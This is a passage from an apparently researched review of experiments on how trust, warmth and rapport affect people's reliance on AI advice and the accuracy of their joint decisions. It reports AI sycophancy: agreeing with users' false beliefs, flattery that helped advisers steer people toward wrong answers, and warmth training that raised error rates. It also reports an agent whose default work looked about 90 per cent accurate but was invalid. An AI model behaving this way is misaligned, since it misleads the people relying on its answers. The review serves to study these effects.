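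When people did open it, they followed 92.7 per cent of the right answers and 79.8 per cent of the wrong ones, so their discrimination was about 13 percentage points. The 79.8 per cent figure overstates how persuasive the model was, because many people would have given the same wrong answer anyway. More than half the answers from people working alone were wrong. The drop in accuracy from 46 to 32 per cent is better evidence of harm.

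Trust was associated with larger differences here than in the quiz. Each additional standard deviation of trust in AI went with about 3.5 times the odds of following a wrong answer (95 per cent confidence interval 1.8 to 6.7) and about a third of the odds of solving a puzzle that the model got wrong. Across the three experiments, people who trusted AI more had a wider gap between their accuracy when the AI was right and when it was wrong. The gap was narrower among people who scored high on a short reasoning test, and slightly narrower among those who enjoy effortful thinking (known as need for cognition). Shaw and Nave also measured trust after the puzzles, so the same doubt about cause and effect applies to their results.

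People with access to the chat were more confident in their answers than people without it (77 per cent against 65), and their confidence did not fall significantly as the model gave more wrong answers. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that people who received AI advice became less willing to admit ignorance, even when the advice was wrong and they earned money for accuracy. Feeling sure after talking with an AI is therefore poor evidence that the answer is right.

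In the third experiment, Shaw and Nave paid some of the 450 participants for each right answer and told them after every puzzle whether they had got it right. Among participants who opened the chat, those without pay or feedback followed 87.6 per cent of the AI's right answers and 80.0 per cent of its wrong ones. Those with both followed 92.2 per cent of its right answers and 57.7 per cent of its wrong ones, so the gap widened from about 8 percentage points to about 35. Pay and feedback did not simply make people more suspicious of the AI, since those who had both also followed more of its right answers.

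Some of that improvement came from people thinking harder about the puzzles. On a puzzle without the chat, the people with pay and feedback were right 64 per cent of the time, against 42 per cent for the others, and someone who can solve a puzzle can also recognise a wrong answer to it. The experiment also can't separate the effect of the pay from that of the feedback.

### Attitudes to AI and judgements of faces

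Pearson and colleagues asked 295 people to judge whether each of 80 faces was a photograph of a real person or a computer-generated image. A card beside each face gave a prediction, which the researchers had made up and attributed to either an AI or people. Half the predictions were right. On average, participants agreed with 30.3 of the 40 right predictions and 17.3 of the 40 wrong ones. The supposed source made no significant difference.

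The cards apparently drew participants towards agreement by the same amount whether the advice was right or wrong. In an earlier experiment, people who judged such faces without advice were right about 67 per cent of the time. Someone that accurate who ignored the cards would still match about 27 of the 40 right predictions and 13 of the 40 wrong ones. The participants agreed with about four more in each group, and their accuracy, at 66 per cent, was no better than without advice. These results don't support Pearson and colleagues' interpretation that people used the advice strategically, relying on it when it was useful.

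The participants also filled in a questionnaire about AI in general. Those who agreed less with negative statements, such as "I find Artificial Intelligence sinister", had lower sensitivity (d′). The drop was 0.15 for each point on a five-point scale (p = 0.004), compared with an average d′ of 0.90. Agreement with positive statements did not predict sensitivity.

Pearson and colleagues' d′ measures how well people told good advice from bad, although they describe it as the ability to tell real faces from synthetic ones. They counted a correct judgement as a hit when the advice was right, and an incorrect judgement as a false alarm when the advice was wrong. In both cases, the person agreed with the card. The averages support this reading, since agreement rates of 76 and 43 per cent give a d′ of 0.87, close to the reported figure. The criterion, which they interpret as a leaning towards answering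 "real", is then a leaning towards following the advice.

On that reading, people who were less wary of AI were somewhat worse at choosing when to follow its advice, though they did not follow it more readily. In the quiz and the puzzles, by contrast, people who reported more trust agreed with the AI more often. This may be because finding AI sinister is an opinion about the technology and its place in society, while the other questionnaires measured trust in its answers. The effect is small, and participants again gave their opinions after the task.

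### When reported trust and behaviour come apart

Pearson and colleagues also asked people how much they had used the advice. Those who said they had always used it agreed with it on 49.7 of the 80 cards, and those who said they had only sometimes used it agreed on 47.9, so people evidently judge their own reliance poorly.

Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, avoided the problem of timing by measuring trust beforehand. They gave 20 professionals at a technology company half an hour to build a model that predicts which employees will leave, with an AI agent to write the code. The data did not record who had left, so participants had to create a stand-in for it. By default, the agent built the stand-in from the same variables it then used for prediction, which produced a meaningless accuracy of around 90 per cent. Of the 15 participants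 who produced a trained model, 11 submitted work with this flaw.

People who had reported more trust in AI finished more confident in the result (a correlation of 0.68) and more satisfied with the AI (0.53), but their work was not significantly more complete or valid. The experiment had only 20 participants, and only 17 produced work that could be scored for validity, so it could easily have missed a moderate correlation. Still, it shows that trust can be linked much more clearly to a good experience than to good work. Participants' stated willingness to delegate was also only weakly related to how much they delegated to the agent. How much they delegated was a better predictor of their results, as those who delegated more got further with the task but were more likely to produce invalid solutions.

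People sometimes rely more on a source they trust less. Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, interviewed eight graduate students about explanations of electrical engineering. The students trusted their teaching assistants but avoided asking them for help, for fear of looking incompetent. Instead they used AI, despite doubting its accuracy, because it was always available and nobody would judge them. One admitted to using it "way more than I probably should". Eight interviews can't establish how common this is, and the study relied on the students' own accounts of their habits. But the interviews suggest that rapport could affect reliance without changing trust, since people may use an AI more if it feels easy to talk to, even when they still think it's unreliable.

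Trust can also fail to match accuracy because people cannot find out how accurate the AI is. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants answered 30 two-option reasoning questions and then discussed five of them with an adviser, for up to five minutes each. For the first four conversations, the researchers instructed a language model to argue for the right answer every time, half the time or never. They used the fifth to measure how much participants had learned to rely on the model.

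When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, they followed the previously helpful model 67 per cent of the time and the unhelpful one 21 per cent. Without feedback, they followed the helpful model 38 per cent of the time and the unhelpful one 48 per cent, so participants had not learned that the unhelpful model was unreliable, even after four conversations in which it was always wrong. Jones and colleagues also found that reliance started high and fell when people saw evidence of errors, so participants seem to have trusted the advisers until they had a reason not to. Of the tactics the advisers used, flattery was most associated with success.

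### What predicts good decisions better

Even perfectly calibrated trust would be of limited use if it were only an overall estimate of how good the AI is, because synergy depends on judging individual cases. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) cites a mathematical result showing that, in general, no rule for combining a person's answers with an AI's can achieve synergy if it is based only on how accurate each is overall.

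People try to judge where an AI will fail, with mixed success. After each quiz question, Yazan and colleagues asked participants how hard they thought it was for the chatbot. Participants who thought a question was hard for it were much more accurate when the chatbot was wrong (0.91) but much less accurate when it was right (−1.55). Overall, they were slightly less accurate (−0.17, p = 0.029). The difficulty rating therefore mostly reflected disagreement with the chatbot. Participants gave the rating after answering, so some may have called a question hard because they had already rejected the chatbot's answer.

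Experts who see the results do better. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), Gor, Sung and colleagues ran trivia tournaments in which 23 experienced players formed nine teams and picked AI teammates from a pool of 16. On some questions the AI could buzz in and answer by itself, and a wrong answer could cost the team points. Teams could mute an AI they expected to answer badly. They muted less when the AI had recently been accurate and up to 30 per cent more on subjects where AIs tended to do badly, such as music and spatial reasoning. Eight of the nine teams scored more by muting than they would have by leaving their AIs on. By the researchers' estimate, these teams captured 79 per cent of the gain available to someone who knew in advance how the AIs would perform. However, 73 per cent of muting decisions came later than ideal.

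Unlike participants in most experiments, the trivia teams knew the subject, learned straight away whether an AI was right, and worked with the same AIs through a run of questions. On other questions the team also had to agree on an answer before seeing the AIs' suggestions. Unusually, the teams did better with AI than either the players or the AIs did alone, and their error rate on these questions fell from 28 to 18 per cent with practice. The improvement is consistent with the reanalysis in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, which linked synergy to feedback. Shaw similarly advises ordinary users to form an answer first and then use AI to challenge it (Dolan, 2026, *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to “cognitive surrender,” study finds*).

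Knowledge about AI may help too. Yazan and colleagues had participants rate their familiarity with seven AI and chatbot terms. People with higher scores were more accurate when the chatbot was wrong (0.41, p = 0.012) and not significantly less accurate when it was right (−0.15, p = 0.402). This is a better pattern than the one for trust, because it suggests that they resisted bad advice without rejecting much more good advice. The overall relationship with accuracy was not quite significant (0.14, p = 0.064). People with higher scores did not check more often, so they may have been better at weighing what they found. But the scale measures how familiar people say they are with some terms, and it could be a proxy for general knowledge or education.

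Theory of mind, the ability to work out what someone else knows, believes or intends, may also predict how well people work with AI. A person who is good at this might notice what an AI has misunderstood and give it the missing information. Riedl and Weidmann tested the idea with a statistical model that separately estimates how well each person solves problems alone and with an AI, adjusting for each problem's difficulty. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) reports that they found the two abilities to be distinct, and that theory of mind predicted how well people did with AI but not alone.

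The theory-of-mind score is close to a useful predictor, because it doesn't just pick out people who would have done well anyway. People who gained more from the AI on problems it could solve by itself also tended to gain more on problems it could not (a correlation of 0.80), which would be odd if they had merely been copying its answers. The claim that people with a theory-of-mind score of zero get no benefit from AI is weaker. Their estimated benefit was −0.07, with an interval from −0.84 to 0.70, so the data are compatible with a sizeable gain or a sizeable loss. People also weren't randomly assigned to be good or bad at perspective-taking, so other skills that may go with it, such as writing clearly, could explain the results.

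Whether the person or the AI has the theory of mind seems to matter. In *Mutual Theory of Mind in Human-AI Collaboration*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) had 68 people make burgers in a simulated kitchen with an AI agent. One version of the agent inferred the person's intentions from their actions and messages and adjusted its own behaviour. People felt that this version understood them better, and they also understood it better. Feeling understood by a partner is close to what people mean by rapport, but these teams did not perform significantly better. Teams in which both sides could send messages did worse than the others, and many participants found messaging a burden in a real-time task.

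### The case for more trust

All of these experiments except the trivia tournaments used an AI that was wrong far more often than most people would tolerate in daily use. It was wrong about half the time in the quiz, on the puzzles and on the face cards. Researchers need enough wrong answers to study, but such a high error rate also removes most of the benefit of trusting the AI. Yazan and colleagues had hoped to take all their questions from a collection that earlier language models had failed to answer, but current models could answer most of them, so the researchers had to write five of the six questions themselves.

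Their own results imply that higher trust goes with a larger gain in accuracy when the chatbot makes fewer errors. For a typical participant with the neutral chatbot, the fitted models imply an accuracy of about 75 per cent when the chatbot was right and 15 per cent when it was wrong. With one standard deviation more trust, these figures become 84 and 11 per cent. When the chatbot is right half the time, average accuracy therefore rises only from 45 to 47 per cent. If the chatbot were right nine times in ten, and trust worked in the same way, the average would rise from 69 to 77 per cent. Accepting every answer would give 90 per cent, so the main problem with a chatbot that good is underreliance.

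The puzzle experiments also suggest that trusting an AI can improve decisions. Access to the AI added 25 points to people's accuracy when it was right and took away 14 when it was wrong, so it would raise accuracy on average if the AI was right more than about 36 per cent of the time. Shaw and Nave acknowledge that deferring to a statistically better system can be the best choice. Pearson and colleagues cite two face-matching studies that also support trust. In one, people using a simulated facial recognition system did worse than the system alone, because they overturned its correct decisions and let its mistakes stand. In the other, people did much better with such a system, especially if they thought well of it.

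Even experts can trust AI too little. The trivia teams failed to adopt a correct AI answer in 3.9 per cent of cases and gave up a correct answer of their own because of an AI in 1.7 per cent. They did worst when one of their two AI teammates agreed with their initial wrong answer and the other gave the correct one, which they rejected 64.5 per cent of the time. Trusting AI more in general would not have helped much here, since the two AIs disagreed. Nor could the teams rely on the AIs' stated confidence, which was little better than chance at indicating who was right when people and AI disagreed.

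Trusting the AI therefore makes sense when it is clearly better than the person at the task and its mistakes are rare and do little harm. The case for trust is weaker when mistakes cluster in the questions a particular person asks, or when one mistake does more harm than many right answers do good. People can also trust the AI and still try to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, participants with pay and feedback got 81 per cent of puzzles right when the AI was right, against 68 per cent for the other participants, and 46 per cent when it was wrong, against 31 per cent. Because they did better in both cases, they would have been more accurate overall whatever the AI's error rate.

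## Do people follow a warm AI more, even when it is wrong?

The effect of tone is easier to isolate than the effect of trust, because researchers can randomly assign people a friendly or a plain version of an AI and keep the advice the same. In the quiz experiment, the warm chatbot seems to have made people somewhat more likely to agree with it, whether it was right or wrong. Other experiments have had mixed results.

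### False health claims in a chatty style

Liao and Sundar, in *Chat but Verify*, report the clearest evidence that a personable style makes people believe an AI's mistakes. They asked 477 people to help test what they described as a new AI health assistant. Each person sent it one prompt from a prepared set, received a false answer in either a more conversational or a less conversational style, and rated the answer's credibility. One of the false claims was that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy in treating cancer (McVerry, 2026, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*). People found the false information more credible when the assistant was more conversational.

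Simpler cues can have a similar effect. *Believing Anthropomorphism* (2024) reports that people rated a language model's information as more accurate when it came as speech and text together. They also rated a system that called itself "I" as more accurate than one that called itself "the system", but only in one context.

Liao and Sundar attribute their result to what they call the negative machine heuristic, the belief that machines are mechanical, can't make subjective judgements and can't detect emotions. A conversational style made this belief less active, and people trusted the assistant more. In an earlier conference abstract with the same design and number of participants, they instead credited social presence, the sense of dealing with another social being. Both explanations could be true, but the change is a reason to be less sure of the cause than of the effect on credibility.

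Every answer in this experiment was false, so the experiment does not show whether a conversational style makes people worse at telling true claims from false ones. If the style makes true health claims more believable by the same amount, people accept more claims overall but are no worse at telling which are true. Participants also only rated what they read, and someone can find a claim about ginger fairly credible without considering giving up chemotherapy.

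The experiment also tested ways of getting people to check. Some participants saw a small icon warning that the information might be incorrect, some had to click a verification button before going on, some could choose whether to click one, and the rest had neither. The icon did not lower trust. People who clicked a button became more sceptical, and nearly half of those who had the choice did click. The required button is the better test, since people who choose to check may have had doubts already. But the experiment used only false answers, so it cannot rule out that the button lowers belief in true answers just as much, which would not help anyone decide.

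People seem to check AI answers because they doubt them. *Determinants of Verification Behavior in Generative Search* (Knor, Reiss and colleagues, 2026) reports a conjoint experiment, in which people judge examples whose features vary at random. Cues to verify did not make people more likely to check AI search results, and the researchers warn that such cues may even reduce scrutiny. People were more likely to check when they were already sceptical about the content. If a chatty style removes that scepticism, it could also remove the main reason for checking.

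### A flood budget with no right answer

*Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026), by the researchers behind the quiz, reports a very different result for persuasion and a decision. The study used an invented city, Harborview, that was planning a flood barrier. Experts had assessed the project's risks and recommended setting money aside for them, which would leave less for other public services. The researchers asked 407 people in the UK whether they would approve this budget and how confident they were in the experts, from 0 to 100. Participants then talked to an assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which used the same prepared counterarguments with everyone, and answered both questions again.

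The AI had four versions that differed in style. The warm versions praised the user's questions and added emojis. The tailored versions explained the arguments with analogies from the user's work, studies or hobbies.

| Assistant | Average fall in confidence in the experts | Approvers who switched to rejecting the budget |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral, not tailored | 11.5 points | 60.3% |
| Neutral, tailored | 4.4 points | 54.2% |
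| Warm, not tailored | 4.0 points | 57.5% |
| Warm, tailored | 8.2 points | 56.4% |

The assistant that was neither warm nor tailored was the most persuasive, though its lead over the warm, tailored version could be due to chance (p = 0.285). Among people who got untailored answers, warmth reduced the shift away from the experts by 7.7 points after adjustment for differences between participants (p = 0.022). Among those who got tailored answers, warmth increased the shift by 4.0 points, which was not significant (p = 0.235). The average effect of warmth was close to zero, at −1.9 points (confidence interval −6.5 to 2.8). These results are good evidence that warmth doesn't always make an AI more persuasive, but weaker evidence that it makes an AI less persuasive.

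People's decisions hardly varied with the assistant's tone. Among those who had first approved the budget, the published counts add up to 86 of 151 (57 per cent) switching to rejection with a warm assistant and 80 of 140 (also 57 per cent) with a neutral one. The margin of error on the difference is about plus or minus 11 percentage points, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect. But an effect as large as the quiz's estimate for wrong answers would have raised the warm group's figure to about 73 per cent, a difference larger than that margin.

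The assistant influenced people whatever its tone. Only 9.5 per cent of those who first rejected the budget later approved it, while 57 per cent of those who first approved it later rejected it. No group decided again without an assistant, so some people might have changed their minds simply because the researchers asked them twice, but that would not explain why the changes were so one-sided.

Neither warmth nor tailoring changed trust significantly. Yazan and colleagues measured two forms of trust. "Emotional trust" was how secure, comfortable and content people felt about relying on the assistant. "Competent trust", despite its name, was whether they thought the assistant was unbiased, was honest and had integrity. Confidence in the experts fell by 3.5 points more for each extra point of competent trust on a seven-point scale, and by 2.9 points less for each extra point of emotional trust.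 Competent trust also predicted switching to rejection (p = 0.040), but emotional trust did not (p = 0.243).

Emotional trust is the closest measure in this experiment to felt rapport, yet people who felt comfortable with the assistant were no more persuaded than others who thought it equally honest. The opposite signs for the two forms of trust could be fragile, though, because the two were highly correlated (nearly 0.8) and participants rated both after they had decided.

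Yazan and colleagues suggest that emojis may have made the warm assistant seem less competent, or that praise may have alerted people to an attempt to persuade them, but they tested neither idea. They can rule out that friendly padding diluted the arguments, because the warm answers were no longer than the neutral ones.

### Liking an AI and following it

Scott-Sharoni (2025), in *Challenging the Benefit of Anthropomorphism on Human-AI Collaboration with AI Voice Agents*, compared a humanlike voice agent with a robotic-sounding one in four studies. People liked the humanlike agent more, but this did not make them follow it.

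In the first study, participants answered trivia questions, received the agent's response and could then change their answer. The more humanlike they found the agent, the more they liked it and the less they changed their answers. This result is based on how people perceived the agent, not on which version they got, so something else about those people could explain it. The second study compared the two versions directly, so its evidence is stronger. Participants made moral judgements, such as what to do when a restaurant undercharges for a meal, and followed the robotic agent more than the humanlike one.

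People agreed less with the humanlike agent whether its judgements were moral or immoral. If moral judgements count as right answers, people became less likely to accept both right and wrong answers, with no sign that they got better at telling which to accept.

In the third study, participants played a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both betray. People cooperated less with the humanlike agent as the game went on, and retaliated against it even when this lowered their own score. Their cooperation with the robotic agent stayed steady. They seem to have held the humanlike agent to the standards they would apply to a person. This is evidence of how people treat such an agent, but the game does not involve taking advice.

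In the fourth study, which used a simulated self-driving car, people consistently preferred the humanlike agent, but their compliance depended on the agent, the car's driving style and the situation. Georgia Tech's article *AI Shouldn’t Try to Be Your Friend* (2025) concludes that humanlike AI was less effective at influencing behaviour across all the experiments, but Scott-Sharoni's own account of the driving results is more mixed.

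A related experiment separated how clever an AI seemed from how socially able it seemed. In *User Reliance on AI Support for Collaborative Partner Selection*, Matej Hrkalovic, Dudzik and colleagues (2026) asked 397 people in the UK to describe an ideal partner for each of two tasks by dividing 100 points among four traits. One task was a money-sharing game, where the partner's trustworthiness mattered, and the other was a set of intelligence problems, where competence mattered. Participants could revise their choices after seeing the AI's advice, which was either a recommended division of the points, with or without an explanation, or general information about which traits mattered.

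People who thought the AI more intelligent relied on it more in both tasks. In the money game, people who thought it more socially able relied on it less (a standardised coefficient of −0.35). In the intelligence task, this link was also negative but not significant (−0.17, p = 0.104). Explanations and general information made the AI seem both more intelligent and more socially able than recommendations alone did. In the money game, these two perceptions had opposite effects on reliance, which roughly cancelled out.

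The study didn't vary social ability on its own, so it is a weaker test than a change of tone would be. Its measure of reliance was also rough. For numerical advice, it counted anyone who changed their points and ended very close to the AI's, even if they had started close and barely moved. People who say on a questionnaire that they trust an AI may also mean little more than that it seems clever. Participants' ratings of trust and of the AI's intelligence correlated at 0.92 and 0.94 in the two tasks, so high that the researchers dropped trust from their analysis.

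### Small talk before mistakes

An AI that builds goodwill through friendly conversation might keep its influence when it later makes mistakes. The robot experiment by Lucas and colleagues tested this with 198 people in the United States and Japan. Between the moon-survival task and the burning-museum task, some participants had an ice-breaker with the robot, which told them about itself and asked about their favourite music and holidays. The others answered the same questions from a recorded voice that did not respond.

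For some participants, the robot then made about one error for every two things it said during the museum task. It asked people to repeat themselves, answered the wrong question or said something irrelevant. These errors reduced the robot's influence only among Americans who had done the ice-breaker and Japanese participants who had not.

Lucas and colleagues suggest that the ice-breaker gave Americans a longer run of good performance, which made the later errors more jarring. Japanese participants may have expected some social talk before starting the task. These explanations are speculative, because the difference between the countries was borderline (p = 0.059), with only about 25 people in each of the eight groups. The American participants came from an earlier study that had already reported the backfire, so only the Japanese data were new.

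The ice-breaker did not significantly change how much rapport people felt, either, so the experiment is better evidence about social talk than about rapport. The robot's errors were also lapses in conversation, not bad advice. People could easily notice them without knowing anything about survival on the moon, whereas a chatbot's false answer about medicine can be harder to notice because it is written fluently.

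### Praise combined with agreement

Friendly chatbots often agree with their users as well as praising them. Sycophancy is an AI's tendency to agree with or affirm users more than is warranted. In *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, Sun and Wang (2026) tested agreement and praise separately. They had 224 people in the US discuss self-driving cars with a chatbot built on GPT-4o. The chatbot asked for their opinion, then either argued only for their side or kept giving both sides. In each case, it either praised them or stayed neutral.

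Praise alone gave people a stronger sense of social presence (4.10 out of 7, compared with 3.56), which was associated with more trust. But praise combined with agreement seemed inauthentic. Participants rated the chatbot's authenticity as follows.

| | Agreed with the user | Gave both sides |
|---|---|---|
| Praised the user | 3.55 | 4.03 |
| Stayed neutral | 4.09 | 3.71 |

One participant who received both praise and agreement compared the chatbot to a "yes man". When the chatbot agreed in a neutral tone, some people took this as a sign that they had argued well. One was sure that it was not agreeing "because it is programmed to do so", although it had been programmed to agree.

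This suggests that obvious flattery may be less dangerous than quiet agreement, because people can see it. The evidence is modest. The effect on authenticity was small (p = 0.033), and the conclusions about trust depend on a statistical model in which tone and agreement affect authenticity, which then affects trust. Participants rated authenticity and trust in the same questionnaire. They also barely distinguished the tones, rating the praising chatbot 4.97 out of 7 for how complimentary it was and the neutral one 4.81.

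Participants' views on self-driving cars did not change significantly overall. In an exploratory comparison, views stayed the same or hardened among 73 per cent of those whose chatbot agreed in a neutral tone, 68 per cent of those whose chatbot agreed with praise, and about 60 per cent of those who heard both sides. If that pattern is real, agreement entrenched opinions more than praise did.

### Why the results conflict

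The experiments differ in what they varied and what they measured.

| Study | Friendlier feature | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liao and Sundar | Conversational style | Credibility of false health claims | Higher |
| Yazan and colleagues | Praise and emojis | Confidence in experts and a budget decision | Less persuasion without tailoring, no detectable change in decisions |
| Scott-Sharoni | Humanlike voice agent | Liking and behaviour | Liked more, mostly followed less |
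| Matej Hrkalovic and colleagues | Perceived social ability | Use of advice about partners | Lower in one task, no clear link in the other |
| Lucas and colleagues | Ice-breaker | Influence after errors | Worse in the US, better in Japan (borderline) |
| Sun and Wang | Praise | Ratings of authenticity and trust | Depended on whether the chatbot also agreed |

One possible explanation is that warmth works differently when a question has a right answer, though two results do not fit the expected pattern. *People are more likely to conform to artificial intelligence in objective tasks* (Hedrih, 2023) describes an experiment in which people conformed more to an AI than to a human when counting, and more to a human when judging what images meant. A humanlike AI might therefore lose influence on factual questions and gain it on matters of judgement. However, a conversational style made false medical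 facts more believable, and people followed the humanlike agent less on moral questions.

Scott-Sharoni gives a similar explanation. People tend to see machines as more objective than humans, so an AI that sounds human may lose that advantage and also face higher social expectations. In Liao and Sundar's account, people believe machines are too mechanical to understand them, and a conversational style weakens that belief. The two accounts are compatible, because sounding human could make an AI seem both more understanding and less objective. Its influence would then rise or fall depending on which effect mattered more. But this combined explanation can fit any result after the fact. To test it, researchers would need to measure both beliefs in the same people and predict beforehand which would matter more.

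Visible errors explain some of the cases where warmth backfired. The American participants could tell that the robot was malfunctioning, the players in the prisoner's dilemma knew when the agent had betrayed them, and Sun and Wang's participants could see the chatbot agreeing with whatever they said. The people who read about ginger may have seen no sign of an error unless they clicked a button. Perhaps friendliness increases trust when errors are hidden and reduces it when they are obvious. The Japanese results don't fit this explanation, and neither does the flood experiment, where the assistant made no visible errors but its warmth still made it somewhat less persuasive.

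Yazan and colleagues propose that warmth matters mainly when people are uncertain. They argue that uncertainty may have mattered little in the flood experiment because a wrong decision would have had no consequences for participants. Yet the participants seem to have been unsure, since they were deciding about an invented city they knew nothing about, and more than half of those who had approved the budget changed their minds after a short chat. An experiment that varied both the stakes and participants' prior knowledge could settle this.

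The difference between belief and choice fits the results best. People mostly rated friendlier or more humanlike systems well for credibility, accuracy or likeability, but these systems mostly did no better, or did worse, when people had to change an answer or make a decision. Scott-Sharoni found this split within the same participants, so it can't be due only to differences between experiments. A pleasant exchange may raise all of a person's ratings a little, while a decision also depends on what they already think and the arguments they have heard.

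The rule is only a rough one, because there are two exceptions. The warm chatbot in the quiz increased agreement with wrong answers, which is a choice, and the warm, untailored flood assistant did worse on confidence in the experts, which is a rating. Even so, a study in which people call a warm AI more credible should not count as evidence that they will act on its mistakes.

The difference in warmth may also have been too small. Participants rated the neutral assistants in the flood experiment 4.49 out of 7 for warmth, which is above the midpoint. The neutral versions in the quiz and in Sun and Wang's experiment also scored above the midpoint, so these studies compared a friendly AI with a friendlier one. A cold AI might lose people's attention or goodwill, but these studies could not have detected that.

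Few of these experiments included both right and wrong advice, which is the main difficulty in using them to judge joint decisions. Liao and Sundar used only false claims, and the flood budget and the debate about self-driving cars had no correct answer. The quiz did include both, and warmth seems to have raised agreement with each. In the moral judgement study, a humanlike voice lowered agreement with both moral and immoral judgements. On this thin evidence, a friendlier or more humanlike manner can make people more or less willing to follow an AI, but there is no sign that it changes how well they tell good advice from bad.

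### What warmth might improve

Like higher trust, a friendlier tone could help people who reject too much good advice from an accurate AI, but most of these experiments give little reason to expect this. In the partner-selection tasks, for example, between 56 and 73 per cent of people did not rely on advice meant to steer them towards the trait each task called for, and they were no more likely to rely on it when the AI seemed socially able.

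Friendliness could even make people follow an AI too little. Georgia Tech gives the example of robotic guide dogs, whose users need to follow their directions to stay safe. In the moral judgement study, people obeyed a robotic voice more readily. If the same is true of guide dogs, choosing the voice that users like best could make the dogs less safe.

Warmth might also improve the advice itself by getting people to say more, since an AI can only take account of a symptom, a debt or a family quarrel if the user mentions it. In the German closeness experiment, people disclosed more to partners who disclosed more about themselves, and the engineering students turned to AI partly because nobody would judge them. Neither study measured whether decisions improved. One drawback of disclosure is that it can let an AI side with users. Sun and Wang's chatbot could do so only because it had first asked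 what they thought.

A more promising use of warmth is to make disagreement easier to accept. When the chatbot praised people but gave both sides, 13 of them said they appreciated being challenged while having their view acknowledged. One liked that it "validated my side, but also offered different viewpoints". People were more irritated and resistant when the chatbot gave both sides than when it agreed with them, and praise did not significantly reduce this resistance (p = 0.115). Still, the praising chatbot seemed more authentic when it gave both sides than when it only agreed, so a friendly AI doesn't have to agree with people to seem sincere.

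These results could change with longer use. Liao and Sundar's participants sent a single prompt, Sun and Wang's chatted for just under six minutes on average, and half of those in the flood experiment finished the study in about 12 minutes. Over months, users might stop noticing praise and emojis, or they might develop a loyalty that a short experiment can't create. They would also see more of the AI's mistakes, if something revealed them. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation with the humanlike agent fell only gradually, as players learned how it behaved, which is a small hint of what longer use could do.

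## Are the AI systems people like best less accurate?

Most experiments comparing friendly and plain AI kept the substance of the advice the same, so any difference had to come from how people responded to the advice. But training a real chatbot to be more likable may also make its answers worse. If it does, a person who feels rapport with the chatbot can make worse decisions even while judging each answer as carefully as before.

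### Training models to be warm

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested whether making a model warmer makes it less accurate, using five models from 2024. They took 1,617 conversations between people and ChatGPT and instructed GPT-4o to rewrite ChatGPT's replies in a warmer style without changing the meaning or facts. They then fine-tuned (further trained) each model on the rewritten replies. Human raters found the fine-tuned models warmer than the originals.

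Both versions of each model then answered questions from four collections, covering trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. The original models' error rates ranged from 4 to 35 per cent. Warmth training raised the error rate by 7.43 percentage points on average, with the largest rise in medicine (8.6 points) and the smallest in trivia (4.9).

People often tell a chatbot how they feel or what they already believe, so the researchers also added such remarks to the questions. After asking for the capital of France, the user might add "I think the answer is London." The table shows the gap between the warm models' error rate and the originals'.

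| User's message | Extra errors by warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Question alone | 7.43 |
| Question with admiration for the model or deference to it | 5.24 |
| Question with sadness | 11.9 |
| Question with a false belief | 11 |
| Question with a false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

Sadness widened the gap, but anger and happiness made no significant difference. The result for false beliefs matters most for joint decisions, because a user who believes the wrong answer is unlikely to reject it when the AI agrees. These averages are at or below the bottom of the range in the paper's abstract, which is an increase of 10 to 30 points.

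### Is warmth to blame?

Further training can damage a model whatever style it teaches, so Ibrahim and colleagues checked whether something other than warmth explained the extra errors. The warm models refused harmful requests about as often as the originals and scored about as well on general tests of knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. Their answers were shorter, but adjusting for length only reduced the extra errors from 7.43 to 6.99 points. Instructing a model to be warm, with no extra training, could also lower accuracy, though the effect was smaller and less consistent.

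In the most informative check, three of the models were trained on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style, meaning direct, concise and emotionally neutral. Their error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the original models' to 13 points lower, so training on these conversations did not necessarily make a model less accurate. But a cold style is also unusual, and its directness may have protected accuracy.

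Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, added the missing comparison by also training models on conversations with the original, plain replies. They used three small models, of about 8 billion parameters each, and 15,870 conversations from the same source. One model's accuracy on the misconceptions questions fell from 74 to 65 per cent whether it was trained on plain or warm replies. The warm versions scored 0.4 points higher on average than the plain ones across all three models and the questions on trivia, misconceptions and medicine. Shi and colleagues attribute the drop in accuracy to the mismatch between the long chats used for training and the single questions used for testing.

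They also found little sign that emotional messages reduce accuracy more in warm models than in the originals. In a test with different training data, emotional remarks lowered two original models' trivia scores by 4 points each, and their warm versions' scores by 5 points and 1 point.

These results weaken the evidence that warmth reduces accuracy, but don't refute it. Extra training may damage small models more easily, as the 8.6-point loss suggests, and Shi and colleagues used nearly ten times as many conversations. They did not train a cold version, so their experiment can't explain why the cold models in the other study kept their accuracy. Warmth training probably makes larger models somewhat less accurate, but some of the 7.43 points may come from general damage caused by fine-tuning. The loss could also differ in current systems, which are several generations newer. Training plain,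 warm and cold versions of one large, recent model would give a much better estimate.

### What this could do to a joint decision

In the earlier yes/no example, rapport raised the pair's accuracy from 0.74 to 0.80, but only because the AI stayed as accurate as before.

Suppose instead that whatever created the rapport also made the AI less accurate. After the rapport shift, the person accepts 90 per cent of the AI's right answers and 60 per cent of its wrong ones, so if the AI's accuracy is $p$, the pair's accuracy is

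$$0.9p + 0.4(1-p) = 0.4 + 0.5p,$$

so each point of accuracy the AI loses costs the pair half a point. The table applies the losses that Ibrahim and colleagues measured for questions alone and for questions with sadness.

| AI alone | Pair without the rapport shift | Pair with the rapport shift |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 (no loss) | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| 0.726 (average loss) | 0.718 | 0.763 |
| 0.681 (loss with sadness) | 0.704 | 0.74 |

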